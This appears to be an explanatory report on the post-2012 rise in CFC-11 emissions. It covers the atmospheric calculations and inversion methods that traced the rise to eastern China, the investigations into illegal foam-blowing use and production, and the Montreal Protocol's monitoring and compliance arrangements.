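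The mix of gases also allowed a rough estimate of the amount emitted. Multiplying the ratio of CFC-11 to HCFC-22 in polluted air by the region's known HCFC-22 emissions gives its CFC-11 emissions. The researchers first tried the method on dichloromethane. It gave emissions of 440 Gg for 2016, close to a separate estimate that China had used 455 Gg in 2015 in ways that release it to the air. For CFC-11 it gave 30 to 40 Gg a year in 2014–17, 10 to 35 Gg more than earlier estimates for China in 2008–09. Montzka and colleagues cautioned that this did not reliably identify the source. Measurements closer to the source later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

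The Mauna Loa readings are hard to explain without new emissions. A change high in the atmosphere could slow the global decline in CFC-11, but it would not make CFC-11 levels at Mauna Loa rise and fall with those of a solvent from Asian factories.

### From concentrations to emissions

Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys a roughly constant fraction of the world's CFC-11 each year. If *G* is the mass of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, *E* is emissions and τ is the average lifetime of the gas, then

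yearly change in *G* = *E* − *G*/τ

and therefore

*E* = yearly change in *G* + *G*/τ

The best estimate of the lifetime is 52 years, so without emissions the concentration would fall by about 1/52, or 1.9 per cent, a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by only about 0.8 per cent a year, which means emissions were replacing more than half of what sunlight destroyed.

The equation requires converting parts per trillion into tonnes. The atmosphere contains about 1.76 × 10²⁰ moles of air, and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams. If the gas were evenly mixed, 1 ppt would therefore weigh about 24 Gg (24,000 tonnes). The true figure is about 23 Gg because the concentration of CFC-11 is lower in the stratosphere.

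Chipperfield and colleagues give average declines of 2.0 ppt a year for 2002–12 and 1.1 ppt for 2014–18. The average concentration was roughly 247 ppt in the first period and 231 ppt in the middle of the 2010s. Emissions were then approximately

2002–12: 23 × (−2.0 + 247/52) = 63 Gg a year

mid-2010s: 23 × (−1.1 + 231/52) = 77 Gg a year

The decline in CFC-11 slowed by 0.9 ppt a year. About 0.3 ppt of that would have occurred even if emissions had stayed constant, because with 16 ppt less CFC-11 in the air, sunlight destroys less of it each year. Only the remaining 0.6 ppt requires new emissions. At 23 Gg per ppt, the increase in emissions is about 14 Gg a year. Using the full 0.9 ppt would overstate it at 21 Gg.

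The answer also depends on the years chosen. The same calculation with the 2018 paper's rates for 2002–12 and the two years from mid-2015 gives an increase of about 18 Gg.

Montzka and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation. Their model divided the atmosphere into three boxes, the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and the stratosphere, with air moving between them at fixed rates. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, it gave average emissions of 54 Gg a year for 2002–12 and 67 Gg for 2014–16. The published increase is 13 ± 5 Gg a year (one standard deviation), or about 25 per cent. A model with twelve boxes gave similar results.

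| Year | Estimated CFC-11 emissions (Gg) | Reported production (Gg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 89.0 ± 4.3 | 55.9 |
| 2002 | 54.4 ± 2.1 | 31.8 |
| 2007 | 51.6 ± 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 2012 | 50.9 ± 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 58.7 ± 5.3 | 0.0 |
| 2014 | 68.9 ± 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 2015 | 64.8 ± 2.2 | not listed |
| 2016 | 68.0 ± 6.4 | not listed |

Emissions well above reported production were not suspicious in themselves, since the bank was leaking. What needed explaining was the increase after 2012.

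### How certain the increase is

The lifetime of CFC-11 could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. Repeating the simple calculation with different values shows that this matters much more for total emissions than for the increase:

| Lifetime (years) | Emissions, 2002–12 (Gg a year) | Emissions, mid-2010s (Gg a year) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 86 | 98 | 12 |
| 52 | 63 | 77 | 14 |
| 57.5 | 53 | 67 | 14 |
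| 67 | 39 | 54 | 15 |

A shorter lifetime raises both totals by similar amounts, so the increase between them changes much less. The researchers likewise found that the lifetime added only about 1.5 Gg to the uncertainty of the increase.

Changes in the winds were a more serious problem. CFC-11 has to reach the stratosphere before sunlight can destroy it, and the circulation that carries it there varies from year to year. If that circulation weakens, the concentration near the ground can fall more slowly even without new emissions. The box models could not detect this because they used the same circulation every year.

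The team therefore put its emission estimates into three-dimensional models of the atmosphere driven by observed weather. After 2012, the simulated concentrations fell more slowly than the real ones. The mismatch was much smaller when the researchers used the 2012 winds for the later years as well. This suggested that the team had attributed some of the effect of the winds to emissions when it used the box model, and that it might have overestimated the increase by as much as half.

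But the winds could not explain the whole change. When the researchers held emissions at their 2012 level, the simulated concentrations fell faster than the measured ones, and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow in any of the simulations.

Later work made the winds look less important. Montzka (2020) said in a lecture, *The surprising case of CFC-11*, that problems with one of the original models had exaggerated the effect of the winds, which explained less than 10 per cent of the increase. He marked this result as unpublished. Chipperfield and colleagues also considered a large contribution from the winds unlikely. After correcting for changes in circulation, they estimated that annual emissions rose by 13 ± 7 Gg between 2008–12 and 2014–17. Measurements from a second global network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), also showed that emissions had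 risen. Without the correction, the two networks' estimates of the increase were 11 and 17 Gg.

Measured emissions include leakage from the bank, but no one knows exactly how much the bank would have leaked without new production. Emissions should have fallen after 2010 as the bank shrank, so comparing later emissions with the 2002–12 average probably understates the new emissions. Montzka put emissions 25 to 30 Gg a year above what scientists had expected. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate a total excess of between 120 and 440 Gg for 2012–19. The range is wide because little is known about the bank and the lifetime of the gas.

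### Whether old foam could explain the rise

The Protocol does not forbid emissions from old foam, so the researchers had to consider whether the bank had started leaking faster before concluding that someone had broken the production ban.

The researchers took an estimate that the CFC-11 bank held 1,420 Gg in 2008. Emissions that year were about 55 Gg, or 3.9 per cent of the bank. From 2008 to the end of 2015, emissions totalled about 460 Gg. If all of this came from the bank and no one added to it, about 960 Gg was left, and the 68 Gg emitted in 2016 would have been 7.1 per cent of that. The researchers found that the leakage rate would have had to roughly double whichever lifetime they used for CFC-11. NOAA similarly calculated that the rate would have had to double in about ten years, from 3.5 to 7 per cent, and considered this very unlikely.

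This argument is weaker if the bank was larger. Starting from 2,000 Gg, the rate would have risen only from 2.7 to 4.4 per cent. That is still a large increase, and most of it would have had to happen within two years, since emissions rose by about a third between 2012 and 2014. Foam spread across millions of buildings and refrigerators is unlikely to start leaking so much faster in that time.

Demolition can release CFC-11 quickly, but the researchers expected it to add only small amounts, gradually. They also expected the increase to begin in the developed countries, which had used most of the world's CFC-11 in the 1970s. But measurements in the United States showed that emissions fell from 2008 to 2014 and did not rise substantially afterwards. Demolition in America or Europe also would not explain why the gas began to appear in polluted air from eastern Asia.

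Other sources seemed too small. Factories can make some CFC-11 by accident when they produce HCFC-22, but the researchers expected the amount to be fairly small and thought the factories would capture most or all of it. NOAA believed that stockpiles outside foam held little CFC-11, so sales of old supplies were also an unlikely explanation. Natural sources are also implausible. Chipperfield and colleagues report that air trapped in polar snow from before industrial production contains no detectable CFC-11, which rules out volcanoes as a major source.

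Legal production as a feedstock did not fit the reports either, because governments must declare it and had reported negligible CFC-11 production for any purpose since 2007.

Montzka and colleagues concluded that the rise probably came from new production that no one had reported to the Ozone Secretariat. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland who did not work on the study, called it "rogue production" in an interview with the Associated Press (2018). The evidence was still indirect, since the researchers had inferred new production by rejecting the alternatives and had not found a factory. But the sudden rise, the difference between the hemispheres and the Asian pollution at Mauna Loa all fitted new production better than any explanation based on old foam.

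### Five years from the rise to publication

Emissions began to rise in 2013. *The chemistry detectives tracking down illegal emissions* (2022), published by The Bristol Cable, a local news outlet in the English city where some of the scientists worked, dates the discovery to a routine analysis of monitoring data in 2017. Researchers at NOAA may have noticed something earlier. *Nature* received the NOAA paper on 7 November 2017, accepted it on 19 March 2018 and published it online on 16 May. The public therefore learned of the rise more than five years after it began, and review and publication took only about six months of that time.

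Most of the delay seems to have come from how hard it was to distinguish a small increase from normal variation. The estimate for 2013 was about 8 Gg higher than the one for 2012, but the combined uncertainty of the two was about 6 Gg. The increase in 2014 was much clearer, but the method needs measurements up to the middle of the following year, so no one could have estimated it before mid-2015.

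Even then, the winds might have explained one or two unusual years. The rates of change of several other gases also peaked in 2015, and a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that alters winds around the world, lasted from late 2015 into early 2016. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, such effects matter less in averages over three to five years. The measurements needed to average 2014 to 2016 were complete only in mid-2017, a few months before the researchers submitted their paper.

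The decline in CFC-11 had already failed to speed up as expected after 2002, which suggested that scientists did not fully understand the gas's sources or how quickly the atmosphere destroyed it. The later slowdown may also have been harder to recognise because it could at first have looked like the same problem. Reported production was near zero, so scientists had no particular reason to suspect a new source.

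Excess emissions built up during the wait. By the end of 2018, the world had emitted about 70 Gg more CFC-11 than it would have at the 2008–12 rate. Montzka and colleagues calculated that these extra emissions had slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22 per cent over three years.

Stations closer to the source could have picked up a stronger signal. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, recorded larger pulses of CFC-11 from 2013. Shangdianzi, in northern China, had no usable CFC-11 measurements after mid-2011 because of local contamination.

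The global network would probably have missed a much smaller violation. A hidden plant making 1,000 tonnes a year would add only about 0.04 ppt a year to the global average, even if all the gas escaped at once, and that average is uncertain by 0.1 to 0.2 ppt. If customers used the gas to make insulating foam, much of it would stay in the foam for decades, and the signal in the air would be even weaker.

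## Locating the source of the emissions

The global network showed that CFC-11 emissions had risen, and readings at Mauna Loa suggested a source in eastern Asia, but neither could identify a country. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) identified China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using measurements from two island stations that catch polluted air soon after it leaves the mainland. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7 Gg a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

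### Two island stations

The Gosan station is at the western end of the South Korean island of Jeju, roughly 500 kilometres across the Yellow Sea from Shandong. The Hateruma station is on a small Japanese island about 200 kilometres east of Taiwan. Automatic instruments at both stations analyse the air many times a day.

When the wind comes off the open ocean, these instruments record the background concentration of CFC-11, which changes slowly. When the air has recently crossed a source, the reading rises for hours or days and then falls back. Researchers use the height of these peaks above the background to estimate emissions. The weekly flasks from the global network are much less useful for this, because the staff who fill them avoid polluted air.

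A single peak is not enough to locate the source of the gas. A small source nearby and a large one far away can produce the same reading, and air reaching Jeju from the north-west may have crossed several provinces. But the air takes a different route each time, so comparing many readings helps narrow down the source. If the readings are high whenever the air has crossed Shandong and low when it has crossed only Korea or Japan, Shandong is the more likely source. A second station helps because air reaches it by other routes.

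### Tracing the air backwards

To use the peaks this way, researchers have to know where each sample of air has been. They work this out with a transport model, a computer simulation that moves imaginary particles on recorded winds.

One such model is NAME, from the UK's Met Office. Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, used it to trace their own air samples. For each sample, they released 30,000 simulated particles at the sampling site and followed them back through the previous 12 days of weather. Every 15 minutes the model recorded which particles were within 100 metres of the ground, on a grid of quarter-degree squares. It left out higher particles because only air near the ground can pick up fresh emissions from factories and buildings.

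The resulting map, called a footprint, shows how much the concentration at the site would rise for each tonne emitted in a given square. Multiplying these sensitivities by a map of emissions and adding up the results gives a predicted peak.

### From peaks to a map of emissions

An inversion runs this calculation in reverse. It starts with a first-guess map of emissions, compares the predicted peaks with the measured ones, and revises the map to reduce the mismatch.

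Suppose there are only two source regions, north and south, and the first guess is that each emits 3 Gg a year. A station records two peaks. The air in the first came mostly over the north, and the air in the second mostly over the south. The numbers are invented:

| | First peak | Second peak |
|---|---|---|
| Rise for each Gg a year emitted in the north (ppt) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Rise for each Gg a year emitted in the south (ppt) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
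| Predicted peak, if each region emits 3 Gg (ppt) | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Measured peak (ppt) | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| Mismatch (ppt) | 8.0 | 2.0 |

The first peak is 8 ppt higher than predicted, and the second is 2 ppt higher. Adding 4 Gg a year to the north raises the predictions by these amounts and removes both mismatches. Southern emissions could explain the first peak only if they rose by 16 Gg a year, which would raise the prediction for the second peak by 24 ppt, far more than the 2 ppt needed. The revised map therefore has 7 Gg a year in the north and 3 in the south.

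Real measurements never fit so neatly. The instruments and the simulated winds both have errors, and there are far more squares on the map than the peaks can separate. If an inversion tried to match every peak exactly, it could produce absurd results, with huge emissions in one square and none in the next. Researchers usually prevent this by also penalising maps that stray far from the first guess. In a simple version, the inversion finds the map that minimises

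Σ (measured peak − predicted peak)² / (uncertainty of peak)² + Σ (revised emissions − first guess)² / (uncertainty of first guess)²

With one region, this amounts to a weighted average in which the first guess matters less as good measurements accumulate. If the first guess is 3 ± 2 Gg a year and a single peak implies 7 ± 2, the two are equally uncertain, so the revised estimate is halfway between them, at 5. If four peaks each imply 7 ± 2 and their errors are independent, together they imply 7 ± 1, and the revised estimate is 6.2.

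Combining many peaks reduces the error only if the errors are independent. If a model consistently simulates air moving too slowly from Shandong to Jeju, or gets the amount of mixing on the way wrong, estimates from a thousand peaks will all contain the same mistake.

### Four inversions

For this reason, Rigby and colleagues ran four inversions. Two used NAME and two used a separate transport model, FLEXPART, and their statistical methods differed. A result that depended on one model's winds or one team's assumptions would probably not have appeared in all four.

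All four showed rising emissions from eastern mainland China. They could still share some errors, since they used the same measurements from two stations.

Earlier work on other gases suggests how closely such calculations usually agree. For carbon tetrachloride from eastern China, Adcock and colleagues cite estimates of 17 Gg a year with NAME and 13 with FLEXPART, based on data from Gosan. For chloroform they cite 82 and 88 Gg, based on data from Gosan and Hateruma. Differences this large would matter for an exact total, but a doubling of emissions should still be detectable.

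Rigby and colleagues estimated that emissions roughly doubled, from 6.4 Gg a year in 2008–12 to 13.4 ± 1.7 Gg a year in 2014–17, an increase of 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year. They found no significant increase in other eastern Asian countries or in any other part of the world with suitable measurements.

They concluded that eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The range comes mostly from the gap between the NOAA and AGAGE estimates of that increase, 17 and 11 Gg a year:

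7 / 17 = 41 per cent

7 / 11 = 64 per cent

The true share is less certain than this suggests, because the 7 Gg estimate is uncertain by 3 Gg either way. At the extremes of both ranges, the share would be about a quarter (4 of 17 Gg) or about nine-tenths (10 of 11 Gg).

### A check from Taiwan

Adcock and colleagues used different air samples and a different method. They collected 135 samples in Taiwan over five springs, from 2014 to 2018, and analysed them at the University of East Anglia in England. In spring, the wind regularly carries air from mainland China to Taiwan. All but one of the sampling campaigns took place at Cape Fuguei, on the island's northern coast.

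The samples contained between 226 and 272 ppt of CFC-11, on average 3 per cent more than the air at Mauna Loa. To find out where the extra gas came from, the researchers divided the area around Taiwan into 15 regions and compared the CFC-11 in each sample with the time its air had spent over each region. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation was 0.495 for the region they called East China and below 0.3 for all the others.

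A correlation of 0.495 is only moderate, and the method could not have found sources whose air seldom reaches Taiwan in spring. The region includes Shandong but not Hebei, which lies slightly further north. So the Taiwan samples support the general location but do not separately confirm both provinces as sources.

The researchers estimated the amount from the mix of gases, as Montzka and colleagues had done at Mauna Loa. For example, China emitted an estimated 134 Gg of HCFC-22 in 2016, and a molecule of CFC-11 weighs about 1.59 times as much as one of HCFC-22. The researchers' estimate from this gas was 27 Gg of CFC-11 a year, which implies that polluted air contained about 127 extra molecules of CFC-11 for every 1,000 extra molecules of HCFC-22:

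134 × 0.127 × 1.59 ≈ 27

They made seven such estimates, using published emissions of four gases. The estimates ranged from 12 Gg a year to 27 Gg a year, the estimate from HCFC-22, and averaged 19 ± 5 Gg a year.

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the other gases. The estimate of 12 Gg relies on a survey that put China's dichloromethane emissions at 318 Gg. Montzka and colleagues had tested the method with a figure of 455 Gg, which would raise the CFC-11 estimate from the same air samples to about 17 Gg. The method also assumes that the gases escape from the same places and in the same proportions all year, although the samples came only from spring.

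The sampling began in 2014, so it could not show an increase on its own. The researchers averaged six published estimates for the earlier period, leaving out the one by Rigby and colleagues, and got 12 Gg a year.

| | Rigby and colleagues | Adcock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Frequent measurements at Gosan and Hateruma | 135 samples from Taiwan |
| Method | Four inversions | Ratios to four other gases |
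| Area | Eastern mainland China | Eastern China in some estimates, all of China in others |
| Earlier emissions (Gg a year) | 6.4 (2008–12) | 12 (2008–11, from other studies) |
| Later emissions (Gg a year) | 13.4 ± 1.7 (2014–17) | 19 ± 5 (2014–18) |
| Increase (Gg a year) | 7.0 ± 3.0 | 7 ± 5 |

The two studies agree on the increase but not on the totals. One possible reason the totals differ is that some of the figures in the Taiwan study cover a larger area. The agreement on the increase may be partly luck, given how uncertain both figures are.

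The two methods are not entirely independent, although Adcock and colleagues describe them that way. Four of the seven estimates scale CFC-11 to carbon tetrachloride or chloroform, and other researchers had calculated the emissions of those two gases using data from Gosan and the same two transport models. The other three estimates are 12, about 17 and 27 Gg. They also average about 19 Gg, so the Taiwan total does not depend on the data from Gosan, though an average of only three estimates is rough.

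Like the global figure, the increase probably understates the new emissions, because the bank was shrinking. Earlier projections that assumed no undeclared production matched China's measured emissions in 2008–11 but fell to about 5 Gg a year for 2014–18. Adcock and colleagues found that emissions exceeded that level by 14 Gg a year, twice the increase since 2008–11.

### Where the gas escaped and where it was made

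An inversion locates emissions, which do not necessarily come from the factories that make the gas. Producers have little reason to let gas escape when they could sell it. Foam makers release much more, about 4 per cent of their CFC-11 when they make foam for appliances and up to about 25 per cent when they spray foam onto a building. The rest stays in the foam. The map of emissions may therefore mainly show where companies were using CFC-11, and the hidden plants may have produced several times as much as reached the air.

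The other gases in the Taiwan samples fit this explanation. CFC-11 rose and fell with HCFC-141b, which had replaced it in many foams, and with carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Adcock and colleagues took the link with carbon tetrachloride as a sign that people were using the gases in the same places, possibly cities, rather than as evidence of CFC-11 production.

They also looked for CFC-12. Factories normally make CFC-11 and CFC-12 together, with each making up 30 to 70 per cent of the output, so new production of CFC-11 should also yield CFC-12. Neither they nor Rigby and colleagues found emissions of CFC-12 that matched those of CFC-11. This does not rule out new production. A plant can make almost pure CFC-11, though with difficulty, or its owners could have destroyed the CFC-12 or sold it for use in refrigerators, from which it leaks slowly. Investigators could therefore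 use the measurements to identify a region and an industry, but not individual factories.

### The part of the increase with no known location

Subtracting 7 Gg from the two global estimates leaves 4 to 10 Gg a year from sources no one had located. Adcock and colleagues point out that the networks covered South America, Africa and much of Asia poorly. A station can help locate a source only if air from the source reaches it before mixing too thoroughly, so a plant far from any station would add to the global total without producing a clear peak anywhere.

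Some of the missing emissions could also have come from other parts of China. Adcock and colleagues' estimates for the whole country were not consistently higher than those for the east, so they show no sign of a large source elsewhere. But the estimates varied so much that several gigagrams from other regions could easily have gone undetected.

There may also have been little left to find. Subtracting the located 7 ± 3 Gg a year from Chipperfield and colleagues' wind-corrected global increase of 13 ± 7 Gg a year leaves 6 ± 8 Gg a year if the errors are independent, which is not clearly different from zero. The failure to locate the rest of the increase is therefore weak evidence for a second large violator, but the measurements also could not rule out violations in countries outside the stations' range.

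### Extending the network

Several regions of the world have no monitoring stations at all, according to NRDC, an American environmental group. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in July 2026 delegates asked the treaty's expert panel on fire suppression why a map in its report covered only Europe. The panel replied that the map was an example based on available data, and that more accurate regional monitoring would allow it to pinpoint sources of emissions.

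The parties have been discussing for several years how to fill the gaps, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. NRDC says the parties set aside $400,000 for a first round of work on possible sites. By July 2026 an advisory committee had identified ten candidate locations in five regions: southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had told the Secretariat they were interested in hosting stations.

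Some countries are expanding their monitoring. China is setting up a large station and a facility for calibrating instruments. Bangladesh already has a site on Bhola Island and has offered to share its experience. Kenya wanted existing stations, including one in East Africa, to get better equipment.

In June 2026 the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund created a funding window for pilot projects. The EU was raising €4.5 million and hoped for approval that year for at least three more stations. But a station is useful only if someone keeps it running, and both Brazil and China stressed the need for lasting finance. A host also needs trained scientists and reliable infrastructure, and it has to share its data and measure to the same standard as everyone else.

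The political objections may be harder to meet than the technical ones. India and Saudi Arabia insisted in July that hosting a station must be voluntary and that the stations must not be used for policing or enforcement. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would also have to agree to it. Requiring their agreement would let a government block measurements that might expose its own industry. South Korea and Japan ran the stations that located the Chinese emissions, and under such a rule China could have objected to both.

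The parties discussed governance, financing, data-sharing and liability when they met in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they acknowledged these issues were important, but could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. Data-sharing matters because an inversion needs the individual peaks and would be impossible if a host published only monthly or yearly averages.

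Countries can still build stations without a decision by the parties, but later spending cannot recover the measurements missed during a delay. Rigby and colleagues could show an increase in CFC-11 emissions because Gosan and Hateruma had been measuring the gas for years before the increase began. A new station can detect high emissions once it has recorded enough peaks, but it cannot show whether they have risen since before it opened.

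## Finding the producers and ending the production

Air measurements pointed to eastern Asia, and later to eastern China, but they could not show who was making CFC-11, who was buying it or why. In the summer of 2018, campaigners and journalists asked Chinese manufacturers these questions. The treaty's technical experts then estimated how much CFC-11 had been produced, while China sent inspectors to look for the factories.

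### What the foam makers said

Manufacturers make rigid polyurethane foam by mixing two liquids, which the Chinese trade calls the black agent and the white agent. The black agent contains an isocyanate. The white agent contains polyols, which react with the isocyanate to form the plastic, and a blowing agent, which fills the plastic with bubbles. Many Chinese firms had replaced CFC-11 as the blowing agent with HCFC-141b, which the parties were also phasing out.

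EIA searched online for Chinese companies in this business. According to UPI (2018), it found 25 factories that made foam or sold the main ingredients, and spoke to owners or operators at 21 of them. Those at 18 factories admitted using CFC-11. The 18 companies were in ten provinces, and EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concludes that the practice was common across the industry and could explain most of the new emissions.

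Several companies knew that CFC-11 was illegal but said it was cheaper and made better foam. One said HCFC-141b cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne more, according to *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* in the refrigeration trade publication Cooling Post. The treaty's experts later saw CFC-11 on offer at $2,200 a tonne, so the saving may have been only about 6 per cent.

The interviews also suggest why inspectors had missed it. One factory kept a stock of the legal alternative "just for show". A representative of another said local officials warned him when the city's environmental bureau was coming, so he could shut the factory. The foam makers would not say exactly where their CFC-11 came from. One described producers who kept moving to avoid inspectors, and another mentioned hidden plants in Inner Mongolia.

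Some of these claims were exaggerated. One company's representative said that CFC-11 outsold HCFC-141b by ten to one. According to government figures, China's foam industry used about 35,000 tonnes of HCFC-141b in 2016. At that ratio, CFC-11 sales would have been about 350,000 tonnes, close to the world's peak annual production in the 1980s. But the central admission is more believable. EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* reports that independent laboratories later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies that EIA had investigated.

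The New York Times had published a similar account two weeks before EIA's report. In Xingfu, a town in Shandong with many small refrigerator makers, a factory owner named Zhang Wenbo told its reporters that he had used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and that no one had come to check. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the newspaper also drew on EIA's findings, but its reporters did the interview themselves. Shandong is also one of the two provinces that the air measurements later identified.

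### How much CFC-11 someone had made

In November 2018 the parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) where the emissions could have come from. TEAP (2019) found that a return to most of the old uses of CFC-11 was unlikely. Makers of flexible foam, for example, already had methylene chloride, a very cheap alternative, and few cooling machines that needed CFC-11 were still running. The panel concluded that manufacturers had probably gone back to using CFC-11 in closed-cell foam, the rigid kind used for insulation.

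Foam makers could switch from HCFC-141b to CFC-11 with only slight changes to their recipes, and HCFC-141b was becoming scarcer and more expensive as its own phase-out began in 2013. Chinese foam makers' use of HCFC-141b fell from 59,109 tonnes in 2012 to 46,338 in 2013, while their foam output rose by 9 per cent. CFC-11 emissions also began to rise in 2013.

Most of the gas stays in the foam at first, so TEAP's most likely scenario required 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year, several times the rise in emissions. If each tonne saved foam makers $150, together they would have saved only $6 million to $10.5 million a year.

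Production on this scale needs a lot of carbon tetrachloride, which reacts with hydrogen fluoride to make CFC-11:

CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

A molecule of carbon tetrachloride weighs 1.12 times as much as one of CFC-11, so 40,000 tonnes of CFC-11 requires about 45,000 tonnes of it. A plant that also makes CFC-12 needs more. TEAP thought that CFC-12 could be up to 30 per cent of the output, in which case 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would come with 30,000 tonnes of CFC-12. A tonne of CFC-12 takes 1.27 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, so the total would be

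70,000 × 1.12 + 30,000 × 1.27 ≈ 116,500 tonnes

TEAP's own range is 45,000 to 120,000 tonnes.

Factories cannot avoid making some carbon tetrachloride when they produce chloroform and dichloromethane. In 2016 these factories could have supplied up to 305,000 tonnes worldwide beyond what existing customers needed. Only China's factories of this kind had enough spare capacity to supply large-scale CFC-11 production, although a different type of plant in Europe and the United States could also have made a substantial amount of carbon tetrachloride. Customs officers had not reported seizing any of the chemical since 2010, and legal trade in it was small, so the CFC-11 producers probably bought it in their own country.

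The size of the plants is harder to explain. TEAP considered 22 ways of making CFC-11 and thought two most likely: very small plants with minimal equipment, or large existing plants that normally made HCFC-22 or a similar refrigerant, HFC-32. Small plants fit the foam makers' stories of producers who moved from place to place. But illegal plants that China had closed before 2004 could each make only 100 to 200 tonnes a year, so it would take 200 to 700 of them to make 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. TEAP therefore doubted that small plants alone were responsible. It also thought that monitoring made secret production at HCFC-22 plants unlikely, though technically possible.

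### What China found

China reacted publicly within weeks of EIA's report. In August 2018, according to Feng's *Ozone-depleting substances test China’s commitment to global treaty*, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in London wrote to the Guardian that the government was determined to find and stop any illegal production. The environment ministry began a nationwide inspection the same month. The plastics industry association called on companies to boycott illegal blowing agents.

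Cooling Post reports that inspectors checked 1,172 enterprises and found CFC-11 in materials at 10 companies that blended polyols for foam. They also demolished two illegal CFC-11 plants, one in Liaoning province and one in Henan. Police detained suspects in the Henan case, but those in the Liaoning case fled.

The inspectors found CFC-11 at fewer than 1 per cent of the enterprises they visited, whereas 86 per cent of the companies EIA reached had admitted using it. The samples differed, since EIA had looked for foam businesses online and the ministry's list may have included many companies that never used a blowing agent. The inspectors also arrived after newspapers around the world had reported the story, and local officials may have given some companies the usual warning.

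China had been finding illegal producers for years. It told TEAP that between 2010 and mid-2018 it had punished 24 cases of illegal production of ozone-depleting substances, 14 of them involving CFC-11. But the quantities were tiny compared with the estimated production:

| | CFC-11 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Destroyed in the 14 production cases, 2010 to mid-2018 | about 84 |
| Seized in the 2018 inspection | 29.9 |
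| Used by one insulation company over three years | 849.5 |
| TEAP's estimate of production needed | 40,000 to 70,000 a year |

Inspectors seize only a small part of what a plant has made, because it sells most of its output before they arrive. Even so, one customer had used more than seven times as much CFC-11 as inspectors had seized from all the producers they caught. The scientists who traced the emissions told Inside Climate News that the two plants shut down in 2018 could not account for the increase (*Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*).

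China's evidence against a large violation came from the foam market. In a submission to TEAP, it said that it had completely ended controlled uses of CFCs. It listed how much of each legal blowing agent its foam makers had used, and each agent's typical share of the liquid mix, known as white agent. These figures imply that the legal chemicals could have supplied about 630,000 tonnes of white agent in 2011 and 720,000 in 2015. That 15 per cent increase is close to the 17 per cent growth in foam output, which leaves very little room for CFC-11.

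But the figures came from sales of legal chemicals and from known users. A workshop that bought its white agent from an illegal supplier might not appear in them, so the figures could look the same whether or not there was a large black market. TEAP considered China's submission and still concluded that production of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year was most likely.

### Penalties and new controls

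When EIA investigated, Chinese fines for illegal production, sale or use ranged from 5,000 yuan to 1 million yuan. A factory that saved 1,000 yuan a tonne by using CFC-11 could recover the smallest fine with five tonnes.

The first prison sentence came in April 2020, for the head of Minghe, an insulation company in Zhejiang province. Hou (2020), in *Nation sees 1st criminal verdict for pollution harmful to ozone*, reports that the company had illegally bought and used the 849.5 tonnes listed in the table. The court sentenced him to ten months and fined him 50,000 yuan. It also fined the company 700,000 yuan and took more than 1.4 million yuan of its profits, according to China Daily.

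The court record *被告单位德清明禾保温材料有限公司、被告人祁尔明污染环境案*, in the United Nations environmental law database InforMEA, shows that the company was founded in March 2017. If it used CFC-11 for anything close to three years, it must have kept finding sellers after the emissions became public in May 2018.

The government also tightened its controls through stricter rules, stronger enforcement and new laboratory methods for finding CFC-11 in products, according to UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11*. Such tests could make it harder to hide CFC-11 in white agent. One seller had told EIA that he could export it in this form without a licence because no one could test for it, and another company said it could label the mixture as HCFC-141b. In 2021, EIA acknowledged that China had introduced several nationwide measures but said the enforcement results still did not match its own findings or explain the emissions.

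### The non-compliance procedure

The treaty has a procedure for dealing with a party that may have broken its obligations:

1. A party that doubts another's compliance writes to the Secretariat with supporting information. A party can also report itself if it cannot comply despite its best efforts, and the Secretariat can raise a possible breach that it notices while preparing its reports.
2. The Secretariat sends a complaint to the party concerned within two weeks. That party normally has three months to reply.
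3. The Secretariat passes the complaint and any reply to the Implementation Committee, at the latest six months after the complaint arrived.
4. The committee looks for the facts and causes, and tries to reach an amicable solution. It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. The country can join the discussion but cannot help to write the recommendations.
5. The committee reports to the meeting of the parties, which decides what to do.

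The parties can offer technical or financial help, issue a caution, or suspend specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including those concerning production, trade, technology and money from the Multilateral Fund.

In other cases, when a country exceeded its limit for a chemical, the parties have warned that they might stop exports of that chemical to it. That threat would have been useless against China, because no one could legally export new CFC-11 and the Chinese buyers apparently had a supplier at home. The parties would have had to suspend China's funding or its trade in other controlled chemicals, such as HCFCs. China was a major producer of those chemicals, so a trade suspension would also have hurt its customers.

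No one used the procedure. TEAP reported no non-compliance activities or reports related to the CFC-11 emissions as of September 2019. As far as the public record shows, the parties made no formal finding against China after that.

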